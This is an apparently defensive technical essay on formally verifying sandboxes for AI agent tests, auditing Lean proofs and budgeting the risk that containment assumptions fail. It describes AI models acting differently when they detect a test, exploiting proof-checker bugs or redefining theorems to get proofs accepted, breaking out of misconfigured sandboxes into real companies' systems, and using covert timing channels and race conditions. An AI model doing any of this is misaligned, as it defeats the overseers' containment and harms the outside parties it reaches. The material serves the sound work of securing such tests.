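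An earlier version of this method assumed that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and action. When Sangeerth and colleagues added realistic randomness and ran a controller from that version 1,000 times from the same starting point, the robot collided with an obstacle in 44 runs. They extended the method to random simulators by estimating average behaviour from repeated runs. But a limit on the error in the average doesn't by itself limit how far a single run can stray. The guarantee also holds only with a certain probability, and it applies to the detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality.

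*SPiDR* (2025) uses the disagreement among many variants of a simulator to bound the distance between simulated and real behaviour. Its distance measure depends on the size of an error, so a robot that ends up a millimetre off counts as nearly correct, whereas under total variation it could count as completely wrong. A bound of this kind needs an assumption that ties the variants to reality, because variants that share a mistake will agree with each other.

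### When the AI can tell the difference

An agent that can tell a test from reality makes $\delta$ large. If half of all runs are simulated and half are real, the best possible guesser who sees the full history is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. If an agent guesses correctly 95% of the time, $\delta$ is at least 0.9, which makes the bound on real risk almost useless. Establishing that $\delta$ is at most 0.01 requires showing that no guesser can be right more than 50.5% of the time.

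Suppose all the simulated suppliers have email addresses at the same domain, and the agent pays forged invoices only when they come from a different domain. The agent would pass all three million runs. The statistics would be correct, but only for invoices from that one domain.

Engineers testing an ordinary controller can often ignore differences between the simulator and the real world that are irrelevant to the task. A braking system that has never learned to react to the colour of the sky will probably brake the same way if the simulated sky is slightly the wrong colour. But an agent that looks for signs of a test can change its behaviour in response to any difference it notices. More capable agents will probably notice subtler differences, so a simulator that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

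Proofs that cover every action don't have this weakness. Moon and Varshney's containment theorem holds whether or not the agent believes it is in a test, because it covers any request the agent could make. Conversely, if a test environment turns out to be connected to real systems, agents can mistakenly treat them as simulated.

### Can a proof be about the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of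 the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson thinks accurate models are out of reach for the threats that worry people most. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The full-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at that resolution would take more than a billion terabytes.

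Dickson's last objection is that a customer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but can't easily check that the synthesiser on the bench matches the proof's description in every detail. A customer using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, and doubts that leading AI companies would agree to them.

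Omohundro replied that engineers already build reliable things without simulating every atom. People use millions of bridges every day, and some have lasted for centuries. Engineers have rules for safe designs and know when those rules work. In Omohundro's proposal, they would write these rules in a language such as Lean, and an AI system that designs a bridge would have to prove that its design follows them. Omohundro accepts that no proof can prevent physical failures, and wants proofs that bound how likely such failures are and how much damage they do. The aim is to secure more ordinary things, such as software, hardware and records of where a component came from, rather than to determine which DNA sequences are harmful.

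A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the rules for bridges work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that follows every rule and still fails. This is a serious problem for Omohundro's proposal, since the proofs were meant to protect against hostile AI systems. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He argued that formal models would have to cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries, but someone still has to specify that class correctly.

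The level of detail in the model also matters. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. It is hopeless to try to prove from basic physics that a ship won't lose power, but trivial to prove it from a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. A useful proof needs a model between these extremes, and only experience with real ships can show which failures the model has to include.

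Dickson is right that every proof about a physical system depends on assumptions that no proof can establish, and Omohundro doesn't really dispute this. They disagree about how often those assumptions can be good enough, and the answer varies a great deal between experiments. The bookkeeper's step limit depends on the processor adding 1 to a number correctly, which processors do extremely reliably. But a claim that the agent's emails won't mislead anyone depends on a model of the people who read them.

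### A self-driving car with a short list of assumptions

Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, tries to show that a proof can be useful in the physical world if it asks for less. The proposed design has several layers:

- A verified operating system kernel rules out errors such as buffer overflows.
- Engineers measure how often the sensors fail and add spare ones, to obtain a known low failure rate.
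- A set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines what a car must do to avoid causing an accident.
- A neural network may drive, but simple verified code blocks any action that would break the rules.

As a simplified example, one rule might say how far a car must stay from a stationary obstacle. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and brakes with deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

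$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is $10 + 40 = 50$ metres. The verified code starts braking before the gap falls below 50 metres, whatever the neural network commands. The proof needs only a few physical quantities that engineers can measure, not a model of the neural network or a simulated city. The engineers still have to get those quantities right. If the road is wet and the car can manage only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 77 metres to stop.

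Manheim makes the problem manageable by redefining a "safe" car as one that won't cause a crash, though it may still be in one. Even this holds only if the sensors are correct, other drivers obey the law, no pedestrian jumps out where the car can't avoid them, and nothing like a lightning strike intervenes. If someone maliciously hides a stop sign, Manheim doesn't count the result against the car, because we wouldn't blame a human driver either.

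This standard is reasonable for traffic, where courts and insurers deal with people who break the rules, but it suits experiments on AI systems less well. If an outsider tricks the bookkeeping agent into sending the payroll to a thief, the employees still go unpaid, even though the thief is to blame. Testers can still copy the design's structure by putting a simple verified gate around the AI system and keeping the list of physical assumptions short enough to test one by one. Manheim suggests similar guarantees against AI systems that try to gain unauthorised privileges or copy themselves out of their environment. He doesn't expect these guarantees to stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding cases that the rules overlook.

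### Keeping several world models

When nobody knows which model of the world is accurate, a prover can work with a set of them. If a safety bound holds in every model in the set, it holds in reality as long as one of them is accurate. The set has to be large enough to include an accurate model, but a very large set will also include models in which almost any action is dangerous.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of models, which it calls theories, and assumes that one unknown theory is correct. If an action is safe enough under the most pessimistic theory, it is also safe enough under the correct one. The method discards theories that fit the observations badly, because they are much less plausible than the others.

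Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before any observations. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of theories that predicted the observations well and lowers the others, and the results are called posterior weights. The method keeps a theory if its posterior weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all theories at least as probable as it, including itself. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < qw$, then with probability at least $1-q$, the following holds at every time and for every action:

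$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{kept theories}} P(\text{harm}).$$

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight doesn't increase on average as observations come in. The probability that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of $1/q$ is therefore at most $q$. If it never does, the true theory's posterior weight always stays above $qw$, and so above $\alpha$. Because the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, the method then never discards the true one.

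Suppose the bookkeeper wants to pay a real supplier, and there are three theories about the supplier's account:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability that the payment does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The account is secure | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| The account has weak security | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| A thief controls the account | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is about 0.7%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the method keeps the top two theories and the bound is 2%. But suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and the testers want the guarantee to fail at most 5% of the time. Then $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005, the thief theory stays in the set, and the bound rises to 50%. A guardrail that rejects anything above 1% would block the payment in both cases if it used the bound, but would allow it if it used the weighted average.

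Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent can pull up to 25 times and doesn't know at first which levers give the highest rewards. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a small $\alpha$ rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With a large $\alpha$, the agent died often. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities was dangerous if it allowed a 10% risk per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk would kill the agent with probability $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

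The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true theory has to be on the list with a positive prior weight, and someone has to know a lower limit on that weight to choose $\alpha$. The calculation also needs exact posterior weights, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the estimator's errors.

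Another difficulty is that the data may record harm incorrectly. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the log reports it. Both make the same predictions as long as the log is accurate, so more data can't distinguish them during that time. With a small enough $\alpha$, the method keeps both. If the true theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, a guardrail can try to block the first attempt to tamper.

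Likewise, two theories may make the same predictions about everything in a simulated bank but different predictions about real banks. No number of simulated runs can change their relative weights. If both theories have enough weight to stay in the set, the bound for a real payment still comes from the more pessimistic theory, and only observations of real banks can lower it.

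## Auditing the proof and its assumptions

Suppose an AI system gives the testers a million-line Lean proof that the bookkeeper's tools obey all four conditions. The testers can't read all of it and don't need to, but they must check that Lean accepted a proof of the theorem they asked for, and that the theorem describes the computer on which the agent will run. Software can do most of the first check, but the second requires people who know the computer.

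### What a proof kernel checks

The source file of a Lean proof contains short instructions, such as "simplify" or "use induction on the number of steps". Programs called tactics carry out these instructions and produce a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps. Lean's kernel, a proof checker unrelated to an operating system's kernel, then checks the term. If a tactic has a bug, it normally produces a bad term and the kernel rejects it, so the tactics aren't part of the trusted base.

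But the kernel checks the theorem's statement only after another program, the elaborator, has translated it from the source file into the kernel's language. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that a bug in the elaborator can't make a false statement provable, but it could lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one the author intended.

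Some verifiers have no small kernel. Dafny, for example, sends proof obligations to the solver Z3 and accepts its results. Moon and Varshney's containment proof uses Dafny, so its trusted base includes all of Z3, and solvers have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, another popular SMT solver, that could invalidate proofs about some cryptographic programs. TBTL found and fixed the bug while testing its own verifier.

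### Unfinished steps and hidden axioms

A Lean programmer can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will provisionally accept the statement. When a theorem has a finished proof, two blue check marks appear beside it in the editor. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the marks don't cover the other theorems that the proof relies on. If the bookkeeper's main theorem uses a lemma stating that `read_file` never leaves `/books`, and the lemma's proof is `sorry`, the main theorem still gets its check marks.

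Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by its supporting theorems. Three of the possible entries are standard axioms of Lean's logic and are harmless. The entry `sorryAx` means that a step is unfinished. Any other entry needs an explanation, because a prover can declare an axiom such as "`pay` never sends more than $1,000" and then derive the required theorem from it in one line.

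The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published had an extra entry of this kind. To save time, Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result. The bogus proof exploited a text-handling function whose compiled code didn't match its logical definition, rather than a bug in the kernel. For a request for a single byte at an extremely large position, the function should return an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. One could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The proof had blue check marks, but the list of axioms showed that it relied on compiled code.

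An automated check should compare this list with the permitted axioms and reject the proof if the list contains any others. Searching for known bad axioms is less reliable because their names can change. The Lean Language Reference uses the name `Lean.trustCompiler` for the axiom that covers compiled code, but the axiom in Trail of Bits' example was named `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A script that searched only for the first name would have accepted the bogus proof.

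Rejecting all compiled code makes some honest proofs harder. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves facts about machine words, relies on compiled code, and a prover might well use it to show that $16 \times n$ doesn't overflow. The Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy, but the tools that re-check proofs independently can't check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

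### Stopping a prover from changing the theorem

A prover can also make its job easier by changing what the theorem means. Suppose the testers want a proof that `steps ≤ limit` in every state the system can reach, and a definition in another file sets `limit` to 1,000. If an AI prover changes that value to a billion, the text of the theorem stays the same, and even a perfect kernel will accept a proof of the weaker bound. Lean also lets programmers redefine notation, so an imported file could change the meaning of `≤`.

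An AI system rewarded for completing proofs may exploit backdoors without being hostile. De Moura's *Why Lean?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks.

The remedy is for the testers to write the statement and keep it where the prover can't change it. A tool called comparator, which the Lean Language Reference describes as the gold standard, works like this:

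1. The testers write a challenge file with the definitions and the theorem, leaving the proof as `sorry`.
2. The prover submits a separate file with the proof.
3. Comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox and exports the proof terms.
4. Outside the sandbox, the kernel checks the terms again, and comparator confirms that they prove the theorem in the challenge file.

The testers also give comparator a list of permitted axioms. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, they can also have a second kernel, nanoda, check the proof. The sample configuration leaves nanoda off.

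Comparator needs a sandbox because building a Lean file runs the tactics in it, and a tactic can contain any code. If the AI system under test also wrote the proof, checking the proof is a risky experiment, and it happens before anyone has established that the sandbox is safe. The testers should therefore check the proof on a separate computer that has no network connection and holds nothing valuable.

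Two other tools compare definitions as well as theorems. SafeVerify, which Reservoir also lists, checks that a submission implements everything in a target file. AXLE, from Axiom Math, reports an error if a definition's value has changed. However, Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns that "a sufficiently creative adversary" can still make an invalid proof pass. Axiom Math doesn't expect to fix this and directs users with untrusted proofs to slower tools that run the proofs in isolation.

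Comparing definitions matters most in large projects, such as the AlphaProof Code proof about Signal that Kohli and Chaudhuri announced, because nobody could search millions of lines for a changed definition. That project separated writing specifications from searching for proofs, so a reviewer can read only the trusted specifications and then confirm that the final proof refers to exactly those.

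None of these tools can check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. If the testers' statement is vacuous, comparator will accept a proof of it.

### Bugs in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that is never true. Any safety bound, including a false one, would follow from such a proof.

The most recent kernel fixes close three routes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for a release on 21 August, describes all three:

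- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test sometimes misses an equality, which is harmless by itself. But the kernel also combined earlier answers to save time, so the same question could get "no" at first and "yes" later. An attacker could use the inconsistency to build a rule of induction that contradicted itself.
- The kernel sometimes misclassified a malformed expression when it should have rejected it, and therefore skipped a safety check.
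- Lean counts how many times a program refers to each object in memory, using a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter wrap round to 0, so that Lean reused memory the kernel still needed.

Nanoda caught both exploits of the first bug, and the third bug didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But it accepted the bogus proof based on the second bug, so programmers who implement the same logic separately can evidently make the same mistake.

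A more striking earlier case involved the Collatz conjecture that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it's even, or triple it and add 1 if it's odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. Nanoda accepted it too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports.

The main bug was in how Lean's official kernel handled certain nested data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda didn't have this bug. Kumar's proof got past both kernels because it also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Exploiting the official kernel's bug worked even against comparator. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

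Some kernel bugs don't defeat the recommended checks. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz "disproof". It could be exploited only if the attacker's code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator prevents this, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The developers then reviewed the kernel and found more problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one, and two of the five affected comparator users.

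One reason for such bugs is that kernels have grown. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes how Lean 4's kernel gained features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and nested data types, and how "some soundness bugs crept in during the process". Coq, now called Rocq, has also had bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Machine Logic mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle.

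The three August bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to affect a proof that a mathematician writes in good faith. They matter much more when an AI system writes the proof and would benefit from having it accepted. De Moura argued in April 2026 that people can trust Lean because it has several independent kernels. These kernels do help, but Kumar's proof shows that an adversary can attack two at once, just as an agent can look for an attack that fools two monitors. Adding a third kernel makes this harder. A computer can recheck old proofs after each fix without human work, so nobody has a good reason to rely on a result from an outdated kernel.

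### An audit of a published proof

In October 2025, two companies, Succinct Labs and Nethermind, announced that they had verified 62 processor instructions in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, of the Ethereum Foundation, examined what the Lean files proved:

| What the audit found | Instructions |
|---|---|
| A complete and correct theorem | 51 |
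| An unfinished proof | 6 |
| No theorem | 3 |
| A vacuous theorem | 1 |
| An assumption that excludes valid inputs | 1 |

Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong specification. They concerned instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, but the specification described loading only one byte.

The first clue came from ordinary testing, in which SP1 failed 2 of 64 official tests. One failure involved an instruction that jumps to a calculated address. A processor must set the last binary digit of this address to 0 before jumping, but SP1 didn't. The theorem about the instruction assumed that the address was already divisible by 4 before this step, which excluded every input that would have revealed the error.

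Alex Hicks then gave an AI agent this case as an example. The agent's instructions were to list every theorem with its goal and assumptions, and to judge whether they were reasonable. It found the wrong specifications and the vacuous theorem, in which a copying error required the same number to be both 0 and 1. A kernel can't detect these problems because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

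The consequences for SP1 were mild. The jump error could crash the system but not make it accept a false result, and Succinct fixed it. The instruction with the vacuous theorem was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone corrected the typing error. But the announcement had overstated the number of verified instructions by about a fifth.

The proofs also rest on four axioms. One is that an optional memory-protection feature is switched off. With the feature on, SP1's rules no longer force every instruction to match the loaded program, so the theorems apply to SP1 only when the feature is off. An auditor can find such an axiom by reading the proof files, but has to check the machine to see whether the feature is actually off.

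### Where verified systems fail

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) made the best-known study of such failures, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified ones, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

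| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Connecting code between the verified program and the operating system or network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the protocols the proofs covered, although such bugs are common in unverified distributed systems. But the bugs elsewhere were serious, and some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. In Chapar, for example, the network could deliver the same packet twice, which violated the consistency the proof was supposed to guarantee. If the bookkeeper's `pay` tool had this flaw, the simulated bank could carry out an order twice even though the containment layer had sent it only once.

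These bugs were concentrated in a small part of the trusted base, mostly where verified code met unverified code, which makes them easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The verified compression library described at the start, lean-zip, has a similar pattern. One of its main theorems is, in ordinary notation,

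$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for every compression level $\ell$ and all data $d$ shorter than $1024^3$ bytes, which is about 1.07 billion. It doesn't cover longer data. Two functions that simply copied their input would also satisfy it, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the library makes files smaller or follows the zlib format. Evidence for the format has to come from elsewhere, such as the test suite, which de Moura reports that the library passed.

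The theorem also covers decompression only for data that `compress` produced, and an attacker would send other data. To test such data, the AI agent in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. The four crashing inputs it found came down to the two bugs described earlier, one in the Lean runtime and one in the unverified code that opens archives. A 156-byte file could make the archive code try to reserve several billion gigabytes of memory. The `unzip` program avoids this by first comparing the size given in the header with the size of the file.

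People can disagree about whether a bug of this kind counts against a verified product. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true, since the libraries also contain unverified code. But a customer runs the whole library, including the unverified code, just as an AI experiment uses the whole sandbox.

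### Configuration and the incidents of 2026

A proof about a sandbox assumes particular settings, and testers can get them wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four tests in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation but entered real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed the same about its own models (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026).

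The last row of the threat model assumes that the testers make no mistakes in the sandbox configuration. In the bookkeeping test, a mistake like the one in Anthropic's tests would make this assumption false. If the testers forgot the setting that blocks the network, a program started by `run_python` could give the agent an internet connection that bypasses the three tools' checks, so effect exclusivity would also be false. The containment theorem would still be true, because its model has no event for such a connection.

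A wrong address could cause similar damage without opening a new route. The policy requires payment orders to go to the simulated bank, but in the model "the simulated bank" is only a name. If a configuration file assigns a real bank's address to that name, `pay` sends real orders of up to $1,000 each, and every order satisfies the condition.

Testers can check for both mistakes just before a run. They can run a program inside the container that tries to reach an outside computer they control, and go ahead only if the connection fails. They can also send a test order and look for it in the simulated bank's records. If they also block the network on a separate firewall, one forgotten setting isn't enough to connect the agent. Testers should be careful about telling the agent that everything around it is simulated, in case this is false.

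### Other assumptions to inspect

A proof can miss communication channels that its model leaves out. For example, two programs on the same machine can communicate through timing alone if one makes the processor busy or idle and the other detects this. At 10 bits a second, they can pass 108,000 bytes in a day, enough for a small company's payroll. To look for such channels, an auditor can list everything the agent shares with other programs, including the processor, disks, graphics processors and log files, and check which of these the model includes. Running the agent on a dedicated machine removes most of these channels.

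*Concurrency.* Moon and Varshney's proof covers requests that arrive one after another. If two requests arrive at once when `calls_left` is 1, both may read the counter before either reduces it. Both then go ahead, and the agent takes 1,001 steps. With 50 simultaneous requests, it could take up to 1,049. A Python program running in the background could also replace a permitted file with a link to the payroll after `read_file` checks the path but before it opens the file. A queue that handles one request at a time solves the first problem. To solve the second, the tool must check the file it has opened, or the sandbox must keep Python programs from changing the folder.

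A limit on steps doesn't limit time, and a safety plan may depend on both. If the agent takes 10 steps a second and a person needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop the run, the agent can take 300 more steps. If each step orders a $1,000 payment, the agent could order $300,000 in payments before it is stopped. If the plan relies on someone stopping the agent, the auditor should measure how long this takes and account for any orders already waiting to go out.

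After 412 steps, `calls_left` is 588. If a hardware fault flips the bit worth $2^{20}$, the counter becomes 1,049,164, and the agent has more than a million steps left. No proof about the code prevents this, and seL4's published assumptions also include working hardware. Memory that corrects single-bit errors makes it much less likely. The program can also store the counter in two different places and stop if the copies disagree. For a proof about the neural network, the auditor also has to check that the running network rounds numbers as the proof assumes.

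*Connecting code.* The verified containment layer represents a $900 payment as 90,000 cents. If the unverified code that sends orders to the simulated bank reads that number as dollars, it orders a payment of $90,000. Both programs may match their own documentation. An auditor should find every place where data passes between verified and unverified code, and test it with unusual values, duplicates and messages that arrive in the wrong order. Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that these places are the best ones to focus testing on.

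A proof covers only the version that someone verified, and most software changes every few weeks. If the developers add an email tool to the three-tool system, the existing proof doesn't cover the expanded system. Gunton found that the SP1 proofs didn't record which version of SP1 they were about, and recommends rebuilding the proofs whenever relevant code changes. For each program and configuration file, testers can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A start-up script can then prevent the experiment from starting if any fingerprint differs from the one in the audit report. The agent must not have access to the script or the list of fingerprints.

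### A checklist

An auditor can use the following questions to check whether the prover has proved the stated theorem:

1. Did people who understand the experiment write or approve the theorem and every definition it uses?
2. Could the prover change any of those files? If so, compare them with a copy the prover couldn't reach.
3. Does the list of axioms contain only permitted entries, with no unfinished steps?
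4. Does the theorem's full list of assumptions allow at least one realistic run, and does it exclude any input that can really occur?
5. Does the proof fail when someone breaks the software on purpose, for example by raising the payment limit to $1,001?
6. Has a current version of the kernel checked the proof on an isolated machine, along with at least one independent kernel?
7. If the verifier has no small kernel, who has tested it, and does a second tool give the same answer?

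The remaining questions are about the system that will run, and each answer should name the person who checked it and the date:

8. Do the fingerprints of the programs, libraries and settings match the verified versions?
9. Has a test from inside the sandbox confirmed that the network is blocked and that every simulated service is really simulated?
10. What does the agent share with anything outside, and does the model include each shared resource?
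11. Can two requests or programs run at the same time, and does the theorem allow for this?
12. Does the safety plan depend on how fast something happens? If so, has someone measured it under heavy load?
13. What happens if a number in memory changes by accident or a device fails?
14. Where does verified code meet unverified code, and who has tried to break each connection?
15. Which changes will stop the experiment until someone has repeated the audit?

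## Deciding whether the proof is enough to run the experiment

After an audit, the testers may have a proof they trust and assumptions they have checked as well as they can. The decision whether to start the agent still depends on how likely the assumptions are to fail, how much damage a failure could do, and how much the experiment is worth.

### The proof's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form with three elements: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, such as a test result or a proof; and an argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

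For the bookkeeping test, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to run this agent in this sandbox for one day. It rests on narrower claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

| Narrower claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The tools obey the four conditions for every sequence of requests | Machine-checked proof |
| The agent has no other route to the outside | Attacks by an independent team, and a connection test just before the run |
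| The four conditions rule out the harms that matter | Review by an accountant and a security specialist |
| If something unexpected happens, someone will stop the run in time | Monitoring, and a rehearsal with a program that misbehaves on purpose |

The proof fully supports the first claim but provides no evidence for the other three. It does make them easier to test, because the attackers can spend all their time looking for other routes instead of trying odd payment amounts.

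*The Gold in Bias* (2026), which ranks the evidence that developers offer about AI systems, makes a similar distinction. One scale grades internal validity, roughly how well the evidence supports a conclusion about the system as studied. Formal proof ranks high on this scale. A separate scale grades external validity, or whether the conclusion carries over to other conditions, and even a flawless proof needs separate evidence to show that it does.

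Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases rely on conditions that AI systems don't meet. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a precise specification, and the safety case mostly stays valid until the design changes. But developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it, and a company that uses another company's model may not learn that it has changed. The first claim in the table suits a traditional safety case because it is about ordinary code. The second also depends on the agent's capabilities, so if the testers replace the agent with a more capable one, they need new evidence that it can't find another route, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

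### A risk budget for the bookkeeper

Suppose that the testers list four assumptions and estimate how likely each one is to be false. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| The testers configured the sandbox correctly | 1% |
| The specification rules out every harmful event | 0.5% |
| The hardware works as the model describes | 0.01% |
| The proof checker accepted a valid proof | 0.0001% |

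If harm occurs, then either at least one assumption failed or the harm occurred although they all held. Therefore

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}) \;+\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{all assumptions hold}).$$

If these four are all the assumptions, the last term is zero because the proof establishes absolute limits. If the proof instead established a probability bound of one in 10,000, the last term would be 0.01%. The four failure chances add up to 1.5101%. This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent, because any overlap between them only makes the true risk smaller.

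A perfect proof checker would barely reduce the bound, to 1.5100%. Halving the chance of a configuration mistake would reduce it to 1.0101%. On these numbers, the testers should have a second person check the network settings before they spend a week installing another proof checker.

The budget changes if the testers repeat the experiment. If someone configures the sandbox afresh each day, with a 1% chance of a mistake each time, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 days is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The chance of a specification error stays at 0.5% because the specification is the same every day, though an error would affect all 100 days. Reusing one carefully checked configuration would likewise keep the chance of a configuration mistake from growing with the number of runs.

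Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on what could go wrong. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic splits the risk of giving an agent access to its systems into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better safeguards and training have reduced the chance, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. The bookkeeper's testers can limit the damage easily. If the payroll in the folder is made up, leaking it hurts nobody. If they also keep all real passwords and bank credentials off the machine, they would lose only a day's work in most failures. For an agent that could break into a hospital's computers, the same 1.5% would be far too high.

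### When the agent looks for the weakest assumption

Estimates like these usually come from experience with accidents, such as how often people forget a setting, but a capable agent may search for the one assumption that is false.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sandbox software contains a flaw that opens a route to the internet. If an ordinary program would stumble on such a flaw in one run out of 10,000, the flaw adds 0.002 percentage points to the risk, and the testers can reasonably ignore it. If the same sandbox, with the same proof, holds an agent that looks for the flaw and finds it half the time, the flaw adds 10 percentage points, which is more than six times everything else in the budget.

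Even the smallest numbers in the table can change this much. One in 10,000 may be a fair estimate for spontaneous memory errors, but a Rowhammer attack causes them deliberately. One in a million may be a fair estimate for an error in the proof checker if a person wrote the proof in good faith. If the AI system under test wrote it, the testers have to consider whether the proof exploits a bug in the checker. People using AI found several such bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026. When the system under test writes the proof, improving the checker could be one of the most valuable things to do.

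Past runs with weaker models can't supply the right numbers either. The testers can instead ask how likely each assumption would be to fail if the agent knew everything they know about the test. If that knowledge would let the agent escape easily, the experiment is safe only as long as the agent doesn't gain it, whatever has been proved about the tools.

### What safety margins and extra layers can repair

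A safety margin absorbs errors of limited size. Suppose the developers could survive a loss of up to $1 million if the simulated bank turned out to be a real one. The proved limits of 1,000 steps and $1,000 per payment allow a loss of exactly that much, so there is no margin. If simultaneous requests caused the counter to miss 49 steps, the loss could reach $1,049,000. With a limit of 900 steps, the same error would allow a loss of at most $949,000.

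But no reasonable margin would help if the bank's software read cents as dollars. Each payment could then be 100 times too large, and 900 of them could come to $90 million. A margin also doesn't protect against harms that don't come in amounts. For example, an agent needs to steal an administrator's password only once.

Extra layers help when one can fail without the others. If the testers block the network both in Docker and on a separate firewall, and each block has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 0.1% chance that one administrator copied the same mistake into both, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 0.11%, or 11 times as high. Having different people configure the two layers would help more than adding a third layer with the same administrator.

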